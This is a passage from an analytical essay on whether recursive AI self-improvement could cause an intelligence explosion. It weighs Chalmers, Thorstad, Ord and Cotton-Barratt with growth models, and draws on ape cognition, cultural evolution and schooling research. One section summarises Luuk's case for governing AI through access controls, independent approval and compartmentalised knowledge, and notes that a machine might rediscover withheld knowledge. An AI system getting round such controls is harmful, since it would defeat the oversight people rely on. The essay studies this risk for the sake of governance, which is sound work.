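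Many people doubt that there is a single property called intelligence, so Chalmers showed how to make the argument without it. His version uses some particular capacity, G, and has two conditions. First, people must be able to build a system with more G than they have. Second, among that system's descendants, more G must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. For example, if one descendant has 10% more G than another, the best successor it can build must have at least 10% more G than the best the other can build. If both conditions hold, G keeps growing unless something interferes. If a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in another capacity we care about, such as the ability to do science, then that capacity explodes too.

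His example of G is programming ability. The reasoning does not require a good programmer to be good at chess or running a company.

Book learning is a poor candidate for G. A scholar who has read everything can teach all of it, and a fast reader can do so sooner, but the pupil learns no more than the library holds. Chalmers noticed a similar limit in brain emulation, the simulation of a person's brain on a computer. Beyond a certain point, a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same person, so emulation alone can't produce greater-than-human intelligence. A machine that learns only from what people have written down faces much the same limit.

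General cognitive capacity is a better candidate, but the argument requires only the part of it used to build AI systems. The size of that part depends on what the work involves. If AI research were only programming, a narrow machine could start the explosion. If it also takes judgement about which experiments are worth running and the ability to interpret unexpected results, G begins to look like general capacity.

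The question of generality also arises for H, because an explosion in programming ability alone would interest mainly programmers. Chalmers called this possibility a correlation obstacle and regarded the size of the correlations as an open question. He softened the requirement by noting that G need only correlate with the capacity to create systems that have H. For instance, a brilliant but miserable designer may still be able to design happy machines.

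He was more worried that the ability would exist but go unused. A war could interrupt the research, people could decide to prevent it, or the machines might see no advantage in creating their own replacements. These obstacles have little to do with what intelligence means, but they are a reason not to treat even a sound version of the argument as a forecast.

### What grows, and how fast

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come near the human level. He disputes the hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than we are.

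Exponential growth is often too slow for this. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Even with a doubling every two years, it takes 20 years. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite at a definite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model that fitted historical world population very well and implied an infinite population by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

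Thorstad questions the meaning of "intelligence" only where the numbers become very large. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad argues that anyone who claims this should explain what "intelligent" means here and why more of it should make a system better at designing other systems.

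Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality was a comparison between Turing and an average person. He suggested that their abilities differed by a relatively small amount, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns don't diminish over many rounds of improvement. He adds that many people alive at the time were more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing computers.

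That last remark is a problem for anyone who thinks the growing quantity is g. It is less of a problem for Chalmers, who can let G be the ability to design such systems. But then the comparison with an average person no longer helps him, because Turing's ability to design machines was presumably far above average, not slightly above it, and his machines couldn't design anything.

Thorstad's other evidence is that exponential increases in computing power have led at best to linear improvements in performance, for which he cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The chess result, however, depends on how strength is measured. Players are usually rated in Elo points, which are logarithmic. On the standard scale, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains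 400 points a decade is improving linearly by its rating and exponentially by its odds. Toby Ord (2026) makes this point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and finds it unclear which description is right.

Research effort offers better evidence of diminishing returns. Thorstad compares discovery to fishing in a pond where the slow fish near the surface are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of spending produced more than forty new approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because firms put in far more labour and money. He sees no reason why AI research should be different, whether humans or AIs do it.

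### A model of the feedback

Machines that do research would increase the effort, while the remaining ideas got harder to find. Economists have an equation for this contest, which Ord takes from work that Charles Jones published in 1995. Written for AI research, it is

dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the capability of AI systems, dA/dt is how fast it grows, R is the amount of research and k is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If research is steady and β is 0, capability grows by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, capability grows by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth falls.

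While people do the research, R depends on how many of them there are. When AI systems do it, R depends on A. Suppose that R = A^ρ, so that doubling capability multiplies the research input by 2^ρ. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λρ − β),

and each doubling takes 2^(β − λρ) times as long as the one before. If λρ equals β, all doublings take the same time and growth is exponential. Growth explodes only when λρ exceeds β.

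Let β be 1 and λ be 0.6, so that doubling the research effort produces about one and a half times the progress. If a system twice as capable contributes four times as much research, then ρ is 2 and λρ is 1.2. Each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only about 7.7 times as long as the first. If a system twice as capable contributes only twice as much research, then ρ is 1 and λρ is 0.6. Each doubling then takes 1.32 times as long as the one before, so progress slows but never stops.

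The next table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings amount to roughly a thousandfold increase.

| ρ | λρ | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |
| 1.67 | 1.0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1 | 0.6 | 12 years | 47 years |
| 0 | 0 | 512 years | 1,023 years |

A β of 1 is rather harsh, and Thorstad's figure for semiconductors suggests a milder value. Doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. The research needed rose eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. Research effort therefore had to double only about once for every five doublings of the chips, which makes β/λ about 0.2. If AI systems had been doing that research, growth would have exploded with any ρ above 0.2. This doesn't refute Thorstad, because growth in transistor counts is not growth in intelligence,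 and physical limits are now slowing chips down. But the fact that ideas get harder to find is not enough by itself to rule out an explosion, because the researchers may improve faster than the problems get harder.

### When the books run out

The value of ρ depends on what A measures. If A is general cognitive capacity, ρ should be well above zero. It might be above 1, since one very good researcher can see an approach that a hundred mediocre ones would miss.

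In a more cautious case, which Ord takes from recent work by Tom Davidson and colleagues, A measures only how efficiently AI systems use computing power. If the systems become twice as efficient, their owners can run twice as many copies on the same computers, so ρ is 1. Ord calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because no single copy has become more intelligent.

If A is book learning, ρ starts above zero and then falls to zero. A system that has read half the literature on chip design is more useful in a laboratory than one that has read none. Once it has learned everything on record, R stops growing, and new knowledge arrives only as fast as human researchers can write it down. The bottom row of the table shows this case with a fixed number of researchers and the same β.

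Bostrom suggested that a system might improve quickly by learning from a collection like the Library of Congress. Thorstad answered that the library is already part of humanity's collective knowledge, which "has only taken us so far". This slightly understates the idea's potential, because no single person has read the whole library, and a machine that had could connect findings by people who never read one another's work. The gain might be large, but it would happen only once.

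The natural reply is that AI systems can add to the record themselves. Owen Cotton-Barratt develops this reply in *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* (2025) by applying the distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence to machines. In his usage, a machine's crystallised intelligence is roughly how well it performs using what it has already learned, with very little computation on the problem at hand. Its fluid intelligence is how much it can improve on that performance by thinking for longer.

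Cotton-Barratt's clearest example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A neural network trained on human games quickly proposes promising moves, and a search then examines their consequences. The search finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so the network can learn from games the program plays against itself. The network then proposes better moves, which improves the next search. Cotton-Barratt calls this a knowledge production loop. AlphaZero, the successor, began with only the rules and no human games, so it had nothing we could call book learning, yet it became far stronger than any human player.

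He contrasts this with a loop in which a system improves how it thinks, which is what classical accounts of the intelligence explosion have mostly been about. But he considers it quite plausible that producing knowledge could transform the world without any machine becoming strongly superhuman at fluid reasoning. To separate knowledge from reasoning ability, he imagines a system that reasons about as well as the best language models of early 2025 but has learned everything civilisation would discover over the next few hundred years. He also imagines a "naive genius" that reasons better than any human but knows only what people knew in 600 AD. It is not obvious which of them would build the better computer, at least in the first year.

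This kind of loop is easier to run in Go, where every game ends with a winner, than in biology, where no comparable moment settles whether a new theory is right. AI research is between the two. A researcher can check within hours whether a small program runs faster, but may need months to learn whether a new way of training a large model was a good idea. In March 2025, Cotton-Barratt judged language models to be on the borderline of completing the loop, held back by unclear feedback and by the number of things they might try. That judgment is now a year and a half old and may be out of date, because the field changes quickly.

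A system's knowledge can keep growing, but the growth doesn't come from book learning. Discovering something nobody has written down takes a different ability, even if the next system can then learn it by reading. Human science has worked this way for centuries. A physicist today knows far more than Archimedes did and can discover things he could not, with a brain that is probably no better. Each generation applied its general capacity to the knowledge it inherited and added new discoveries. Hanson and Yudkowsky, among others, have long disputed how much of this progress comes from accumulated knowledge and how much from general capacity.

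### The tenth that stays human

A high ρ is not enough if AI systems can do only part of the job. Suppose that a tenth of research time goes on tasks that only people can do, one after another with the rest, and that machines do everything else s times as fast as people did. Then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/s).

If machines account for 90% of the time a process takes, making them ten times as fast speeds up the whole process by a factor of 5.3, and making them a hundred times as fast speeds it up by 9.2. Even if the machines took no time, the factor would be only 10. Thorstad, following Philippe Aghion and colleagues, applies the same calculation to algorithms, where a few components that nobody can speed up limit the gains from speeding up all the others.

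The formula implies that book learning alone would speed up research only a little. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher spends a tenth of the day finding and recalling known results. A machine that did this instantly would leave the other nine-tenths unchanged, and research would go 11% faster.

The human share could fall below a tenth. Researchers freed from other tasks could divide the remaining work among themselves, unless it consisted of waiting for something, and the machines might learn to do it. If the share fell to 1%, the maximum speed-up would rise to a hundredfold. An unlimited speed-up requires the share to fall to zero, and the last few tasks are likely to be the ones where ability at other tasks helps least. Generality matters most at this point, because a machine with outstanding average ability can still leave the whole process waiting for a person if there is one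 necessary task it can't do.

But Ord points out that even a tenfold speedup would compress a decade of ordinary progress into each year, bringing many of the dangers people associate with an explosion without changing the shape of the curve. Researchers have only begun to measure how close AI systems have come to any such speedup.

### How long each round takes

The equation above makes explosions look too easy because it treats improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better system began to build its successor at every instant. In practice, somebody has to design and train each system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

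Whether capability grows continuously or in steps makes a large difference. Suppose that capability starts at 2 and that its growth rate per year equals its square. If growth is continuous, capability becomes infinite after six months. If instead each system takes a year to build and adds the square of its predecessor's capability to that capability, the sequence over four years is 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This growth is fast, but capability is finite at every date, and after six months the first successor isn't ready.

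If each round of self-improvement takes the same time, no improvement per round, however large, can produce infinite growth in a finite time, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Ord proves that such growth occurs if and only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, and capability eventually passes every limit. A version of the argument by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, meets both conditions. He imagined machines that work on faster computers, so that one doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and all of them together take four years.

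The improvements can be modest if the rounds shorten quickly enough. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* of a year, there is no singularity in the mathematical sense, even with very large gains from each round, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, grows without limit. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, and gains as small as 1/*n* per round are enough for a singularity.

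Nobody expects generation times to reach zero. According to Ord, a feedback loop in AI research takes seconds when a system rewrites the software around itself, months when the improvement is a better training method, and decades when it is a new chipmaking technology. The fast loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so they probably run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

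A minimum generation time would stop capability from reaching infinity in the table's explosive case. Suppose each doubling is one round and no round can take less than a month. The minimum begins to matter after 18 doublings, when capability has increased about 262,000 times in a little over seven years. Capability then doubles every month, so I doubt the limit would much reassure anyone living through it.

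Ord expects something similar. Growth would begin at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI systems took over more of the work, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds of improvement could get no shorter, and finally level off. One possible limit he mentions is the training data, which lacks a lot of information in many fields, especially information that is hard to put into words. A very intelligent system could then be unable to learn certain skills because nobody had recorded the necessary information.

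His analysis also shows that an impressive graph can prove very little. Suppose we measure a system by the average number of questions it answers between mistakes. This number becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, even though its exam score has only reached 100%. Singular growth in book learning could look like this. The system would have learned all the material, but whether it could design a better system would be as uncertain as before.

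Rescaling is less of a worry than Chalmers thought. He pointed out that an explosion on one scale may not be an explosion on its logarithm, and Ord agrees that exponential growth on one scale can be linear on another. But if capability becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. Two measures can disagree about a mathematical singularity only if one can increase without limit and the other cannot, as with the questions and the exam score. We also can't predict an explosion from a few years of growth, because it depends on whether the rounds keep getting shorter afterwards.

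### Keeping knowledge from a machine

If a machine needs knowledge as well as general capacity, people might slow it down by withholding knowledge. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, explicitly bases this policy on the distinction between knowledge and intelligence in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). He defines knowledge as what a system can look up without running experiments or gaining new access. He defines intelligence as how often the system's proposed hypotheses pass a test, compared with other systems that have the same knowledge and computing budget, and control as the actions the system is able and permitted to carry out.

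The case for the importance of knowledge rests largely on the example of Archimedes. Luuk argues that Archimedes was probably as able as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity, because he had no algebraic notation, no calculus and none of the experimental results that Einstein's generation could build on. A superintelligent machine would likewise start with the knowledge of its time and have to wait for experiments.

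That argument is persuasive about general capacity without knowledge, but it is less worrying for believers in an intelligence explosion than it may seem, because nobody proposes to start the machine with only what people knew in ancient Syracuse.

Luuk also simulates a search for useful hypotheses. A system with intelligence *s* picks the best available hypothesis with probability *s*, and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction *r* is productive. Its chance of picking a productive one is *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*. If one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, a system with an *s* of 0.9 succeeds with probability 0.901 and one with an *s* of 0.1 with probability 0.109, so the better system finds the next success about 8.3 times as fast. The ratio can't exceed nine (0.9/0.1), however rare productive hypotheses are. Luuk assumes that physical experiments take a hundred times as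 long as digital tests, so even a system that always picks the best hypothesis needs 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting.

The ceiling of nine follows from the choice of 0.9 and 0.1, so it isn't a discovery about intelligence. Luuk's own comparison with a nearly random searcher allows a ceiling of a thousand. The intelligence in the simulation also only chooses from a list. A good scientist can shorten the search by adding hypotheses to the list or thinking of one experiment that eliminates half of it, and the simulation leaves out both. The assumption that tests take time is much harder to dispute.

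Luuk concludes that governments and companies should restrict what AI systems can do and know, rather than rely on limiting their intelligence. The recommendations include giving each system only the access it needs, requiring independent approval for critical actions, selecting training data carefully and keeping dangerous knowledge in separate compartments. Luuk concedes that less intelligent systems made slower progress in every simulated scenario. But a limit on intelligence would make systems less useful, so developers would resist it, and if progress became very fast, nobody could impose it in time.

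Limiting a system's knowledge also makes it less useful, since a system that has not read the chemistry literature is not much help to a chemist. Restrictions on access are easier to defend because they would be sensible whether or not an intelligence explosion is possible. For self-improvement, the trouble with limiting knowledge is that a machine may be able to rediscover what people have kept from it. Luuk answers that experiments are slow, but he makes an exception for purely digital work, where tests can be fast and run in parallel, and much AI research is work of that kind.

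## Humans and other apes

Comparing humans with chimpanzees is one way to see what general capacity adds to knowledge. The two lineages split about six million years ago, and only the human one went on to design computers. Yudkowsky used the comparison against François Chollet in 2017, and the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives the usual version of the argument. Humans are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and as a result they control the future of chimpanzees, which have no such control over humans. A machine smarter than people by a similar margin might then control our future. How much this proves depends on what the human advantage consists of, and the people who study apes disagree about that.

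### A species of giants

Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the case is in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that people who hear the word "intelligence" think of Einstein when they should think of humans. He argued that humans are so much more intelligent than lizards that differences in g between people are only "millimeter height differences among a species of giants".

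The Fly-Q example shows only that g and general capacity are different things. Yudkowsky also claimed that the differences among people are tiny compared with the difference between people and other animals, and he had a genetic reason for expecting this. Suppose that a complex adaptation needs ten genes and that half the population carries each of them, independently of the rest. Only one individual in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰) will have all ten. A gene that helps only when the other nine are present gives no reliable advantage until those nine are common. Complex machinery therefore can't evolve in a sexually reproducing species without becoming universal. If general intelligence is machinery of this kind, every healthy person has all of it, and individuals differ only in small adjustments.

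The chapter repeats Yudkowsky's warning against picturing a superhuman AI as book-smart. He thought that using a political genius such as Otto von Bismarck as the model instead of Einstein would be the same kind of mistake, because the whole range from the village idiot to either man is a tiny part of the range from amoeba to human.

Yudkowsky drew two scales of intelligence in his essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). The everyday scale is a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On Yudkowsky's line, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. The two humans are close together, and the chimpanzee is far below both. He added that a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of the two humans was the genius, and that both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum.

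Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had been reading about brains the size of Jupiter from the age of twelve. He admitted that this was generalising from fiction. Science fiction may help people imagine a longer scale of intelligence, but it isn't evidence of the distances between points on that scale.

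### How far Einstein is from the village idiot

The diagram has no unit. In the discussion below the essay, Anna Salamon pointed out that one could measure either how much design work a mind requires or how much that mind can accomplish. Measured by design work, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is obviously much larger than the gap between the village idiot and Einstein, because evolution took so long to cross it. The answer is less clear if one measures accomplishment, since the village idiot will contribute no more to physics than the chimpanzee. Yudkowsky conceded that this was less obvious, but he wanted a scale for whatever produces accomplishments. If someone locked one of two identical Einsteins in an asylum and let the other do physics, only the second would have achievements, though their brains were the same.

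A commenter called bob_unwin9 raised an objection that bears on book learning. Einstein and the village idiot share most of their automatic abilities. Both learned a language as children without lessons, and both understand roughly what other people want and how solid objects behave. But conscious reasoning may be different. The commenter had the impression that people who are good at it get through more in half an hour than an average person does in a lifetime, and that they may owe much of this to reasoning skills their culture took a very long time to develop. Learning those skills requires basic abilities such as g, but once people have learned them, they may differ much more in reasoning than in g.

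The half-hour is surely an exaggeration, and the commenter had no measurements. The objection is still good, because it explains how a small difference in brains could lead to a large difference in performance. If it is right, some of the distance between Einstein and the village idiot is book learning. Yudkowsky could accept this and keep his diagram as a chart of brain designs, but he couldn't use it to argue that a machine that performed as well as the village idiot would soon perform as well as Einstein.

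AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* instead measures the human range by how long machines have taken to cross it. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion, and programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but none beat the second-highest-rated player in history until 1994. These are long times if the human range is only a dot on the scale of intelligence. AI Impacts concede that most of their examples are board games and that general intelligence may behave differently. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, though he noted that the error was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five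 years.

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander discussed how people with nearly identical brains can differ so much in intelligence. He began with AI Impacts' explanation that people carry different numbers of harmful mutations, because new ones appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Runners' bodies also have almost the same design, yet the fastest can run a mile in a quarter of the time a mediocre runner needs.

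If the explanation is right, the range of intelligence among humans is little evidence of how hard it would be to build something more intelligent than Einstein. The explanation does not make the gap between humans and chimpanzees any larger or smaller.

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether humans are better than apes at everything mental, and by about the same amount. They gave the same sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were several years away from reading and school. The apes lived in African and Indonesian sanctuaries. Each participant spent between three and five hours on the tasks.

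Ten tasks concerned the physical world. In one, the experimenter hid a reward under a cup and moved the cups around. In another, the participant needed a stick to reach the reward. The other six tasks were social, such as copying a solution somebody had just demonstrated, or working out what an adult was trying and failing to do. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
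|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding gaze and intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did about twice as well on the social ones. Tomasello and Moll (2010) argue that if humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by the same amount on both kinds of task. (Tomasello also worked on the experiment.) Herrmann and colleagues proposed that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and that most other human abilities develop through the use of these skills. They suggested that a child who grew up outside any human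 culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

The averages don't show how much results varied between tasks. Chimpanzees were far better than children at using the stick, by 74% to 23%, but children did better on the other three causal tasks. For example, when the experimenter shook two cups and only one rattled, children chose correctly 85% of the time and chimpanzees 61%. The researchers acknowledge that humans may therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be a broader capacity than social learning, and closer to what Yudkowsky means by intelligence.

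Much of the social gap also comes from one task. The social score is the average of three scales, and the scale for learning from a demonstration had only three trials. Without that scale, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. This is still a large lead, and copying a demonstration is the skill a species would need for culture. But the children were not twice as good at every social task. The species did not differ when participants had to point at a cup to get a reward.

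A more serious difficulty is that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half. If humans have a greater general capacity that matures slowly, toddlers might not show it yet. Adult humans reason about the physical world better than adult chimpanzees do. Herrmann and colleagues would attribute most of the improvement between toddlerhood and adulthood to culture, while someone who believes in general intelligence would attribute it to brain growth. Since the children were tested only at two and a half, the experiment can't show which explanation is right. It is evidence against the simple idea that humans are ahead in all respects from the beginning.

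The researchers mention that domestic dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Dogs have not accumulated any technology, so social skill alone can't explain the human advantage.

### Burke, Wills and the nardoo fern

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, credits culture even more. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that humans dominate the planet mainly because they learn from one another and add to what they learn over many generations. No individual, however clever, could work out most of this knowledge alone. Henrich illustrates this with European explorers who ran out of supplies in places where local people lived comfortably.

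In 1860, Robert Burke and William Wills led an expedition from Melbourne across Australia. They reached the north of the continent, but on the way back they became stranded at Cooper Creek, in the country of the Yandruwandha people. The Yandruwandha ate cakes made from nardoo, a fern, and the explorers learned to collect it and grind it into flour. Wills recorded in his journal that they ate large quantities and grew steadily weaker. Both men died in mid-1861. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived.

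Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha reduced the danger by, for example, washing the flour with plenty of water. The explorers had copied only part of the procedure. Nobody at Cooper Creek could have explained the chemistry, because no one discovered vitamins until the twentieth century. A sensible person might well have skipped the washing to save effort, since nothing bad happens on the first day. Henrich concludes that people often do better by copying a custom faithfully than by thinking about what it is for.

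The diagnosis is retrospective, and the men were also short of other food. Still, the story shows the difference between knowledge and capacity unusually clearly. Burke and Wills had the same kind of brain as their hosts and lacked only their knowledge, and this probably contributed to their deaths. But the story doesn't explain the difference between humans and apes. King survived because he could join the Yandruwandha and live as they did. A chimpanzee could have spent its whole life at Cooper Creek without learning to make the cakes, much less to improve the recipe.

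### Faster wheels without better theories

The people who started a custom that works may have understood why it worked. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested whether a technology can improve without such understanding by asking French university students to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide to any of twelve positions. Two variables determine how fast the wheel covers the track. It spins up more easily when the weights are near the axle, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass is in the right place.

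The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and the next student in the chain saw the settings and times of the last two. Afterwards, everyone predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The students earned more money if they and their successors did well.

On their last attempts, the first students in each chain built wheels that averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for the track. The fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7 metres per hour, or about 25 seconds, and the fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres per hour. Scores on the ten questions did not improve, averaging 4.6 for the first students and 4.5 for the last.

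In another 14 chains, each student could also write down a theory for the next. The wheels got faster at about the same rate as before. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both variables. Students who inherited a theory about one variable understood that variable better and the other one worse. They mostly built wheels that fitted the theory, so they rarely saw the effect of the other variable.

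Derex and colleagues showed that a technology can improve without individuals understanding it. But the students in their experiment still needed some intelligence. There are 20,736 ways to place the weights, and a chain tried only 25 of them. The researchers observe that the students tended to put the centre of mass in a useful place, so they weren't searching at random. The students also knew what the task was, could compare two times and could copy a setting exactly. Robert Boyd, one of the experimenters, has said that intelligence matters for human adaptation but is not enough.

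The wheel was also an easy problem, with two variables and a result within half a minute. The researchers expect understanding to be even less complete for a tool like a bow, which has many more dimensions. That seems right, but the extra dimensions could equally mean that small unguided changes work less well and individual insight matters more.

### The cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a larger role. In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), he develops an idea from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore, who held that humans evolved to live by working out how the world behaves. Plants defend themselves with poisons and animals with speed or armour, but they can improve these defences only by evolving over many generations, whereas a person can think of a trap or a way of cooking out the poison in one lifetime. Pinker also argues that know-how,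 cooperation and language evolved together, since a good idea is worth more to someone who can trade it or teach it to relatives.

Pinker and Henrich agree more than their examples suggest, since both accept that humans reason and learn from one another. They disagree about how much of the design of a kayak or bow came from people who understood what they were doing, and how much came from people who copied the best one available and occasionally made a lucky change. The wheel experiment supports Henrich's view that technology can develop this second way, but it doesn't show how often it did.

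Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik found in their review *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017) that recent studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence in those animals too. Woodley of Menie, Fernandes and Hopkins (2015), in *The more g-loaded, the more heritable, evolvable, and phenotypically variable*, built on an earlier study that had found a heritable general factor (g) among individual chimpanzees. If chimpanzees have a g, then having one is not what makes humans special. Yudkowsky's remark about giants would lead us to expect this.

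When researchers compare whole species, a primate species that does well on one measure of mental ability also tends to do well on others. Some researchers call the common factor "Big G", to distinguish it from Spearman's g, which is measured within a species. Big G is much closer to general cognitive capacity than g is, and it makes a purely social explanation of the human advantage less likely. Burkart and her colleagues think Big G is g on a larger scale, but others think the two have different causes.

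Burkart and her colleagues argue that general intelligence and culture reinforced each other. Young animals build many of their skills through social learning, they say, and large brains evolve more readily in species where the young have plenty to learn from others. On this account, it may make no sense to ask which of the two made humans successful, because their effects can't be separated.

Accumulated culture alone cannot explain the human advantage, because culture is available to apes as well. The apes that Herrmann and colleagues tested had grown up in close contact with people who fed and cared for them, yet they learned almost nothing from a demonstration. Some capacity in the human brain must explain why children learn so much from the same kind of company. Henrich can accept this, because he also believes that human brains evolved to learn from culture. But if the capacity to learn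 from others is general, then general capacity comes before culture.

Whether humans' cognitive advantage over other apes is general remains unsettled. If Tomasello is right, evolution gave humans a fairly specific talent for learning from and cooperating with other people, and culture broadened what they could do with it. If Yudkowsky is right, a good deal of that breadth comes from the brain itself. The history of the species fits either account. Humans of 100,000 years ago seem to have had brains much like ours, but for most of the time since then they built no advanced technology, so the brain alone was not sufficient for it. The human brain was still necessary, since chimpanzees had just as long and accumulated hardly anything.

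### What a machine could gain from reading

Henrich thinks most human power comes from inherited knowledge, whereas Yudkowsky treats book smarts as a caricature of intelligence. If Henrich is right, a machine that could read everything humans have written would be in a strong position, though it would still miss whatever nobody wrote down. Wills, for example, could read and write, but he had no book that explained how to prepare nardoo.

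Henrich's view also changes what an intelligence explosion would look like. If progress comes from a large population whose members try variations and copy the best, one well-read machine adds only one member. A million copies could produce fast cultural evolution without any of them being a genius, especially if each could pass on an improvement exactly and at once, which the students with their one-sided theories could not do.

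In Pinker's or Yudkowsky's view, the library is material to reason with, and a machine much better than people at solving new problems might surpass them after reading no more than a good student does. Even a machine much worse than people at this could answer questions about every recipe in the library, because people had already done the reasoning and written down the results.

Finally, suppose the decisive human capacity is the ability to accumulate culture, which requires both learning what others know and adding to it. A machine that learns from text evidently has the first ability, and no other ape has anything like it. Evolution combined the two in humans, but engineers might build a machine that is superb at the first and poor at the second.

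## Children in school and children in markets

Schools teach what earlier generations found out, so studying schoolchildren is a good way to see how book learning affects general capacity. If schooling improves only what schools teach, pupils leave with more knowledge but no greater ability to learn, and the same would presumably be true of a machine that worked through every textbook. If studying also makes people better at learning things they have never studied, book learning could create a loop rather like Good's, in which each round of study makes the next more productive.

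People with more schooling have higher IQ scores, but this doesn't show that schooling raises them, because able children tend to stay at school longer. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied about a thousand Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age eleven, before any of them could leave school. Their scores correlated at 0.42 with the years of education they went on to complete. Later schooling can't have raised those earlier scores, so at least part of the link must have another explanation, and the obvious one is that ability affects how long children stay at school.

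### Natural experiments

The cleanest way to measure the effect of school would be to choose half the children at random and end their schooling at fourteen, but few parents would agree to that. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to a child's ability determines how much schooling the child gets.

The birthday rule for starting school is one example. Suppose that a child born on 31 December starts school a year before a child born the next day. When they are ten, the first child has had one more year of schooling. If that child solves 24 puzzles on a test and the other solves 20, the extra four are the effect of a year at school. Very few children are born on those two days, so researchers plot scores against age within each school year, extend the two lines to the cutoff date and measure the gap between them.

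In 1989, Sorel Cahan and Nora Cohen used the school-entry cutoff to separate the effects of schooling and age in more than 12,000 Israeli children. Schooling raised scores on all twelve of their tests, and a year of school made about twice as much difference as a year of age. The method goes wrong if parents hold immature children back or push bright ones ahead, because the children on either side of the cutoff then differ in more than schooling.

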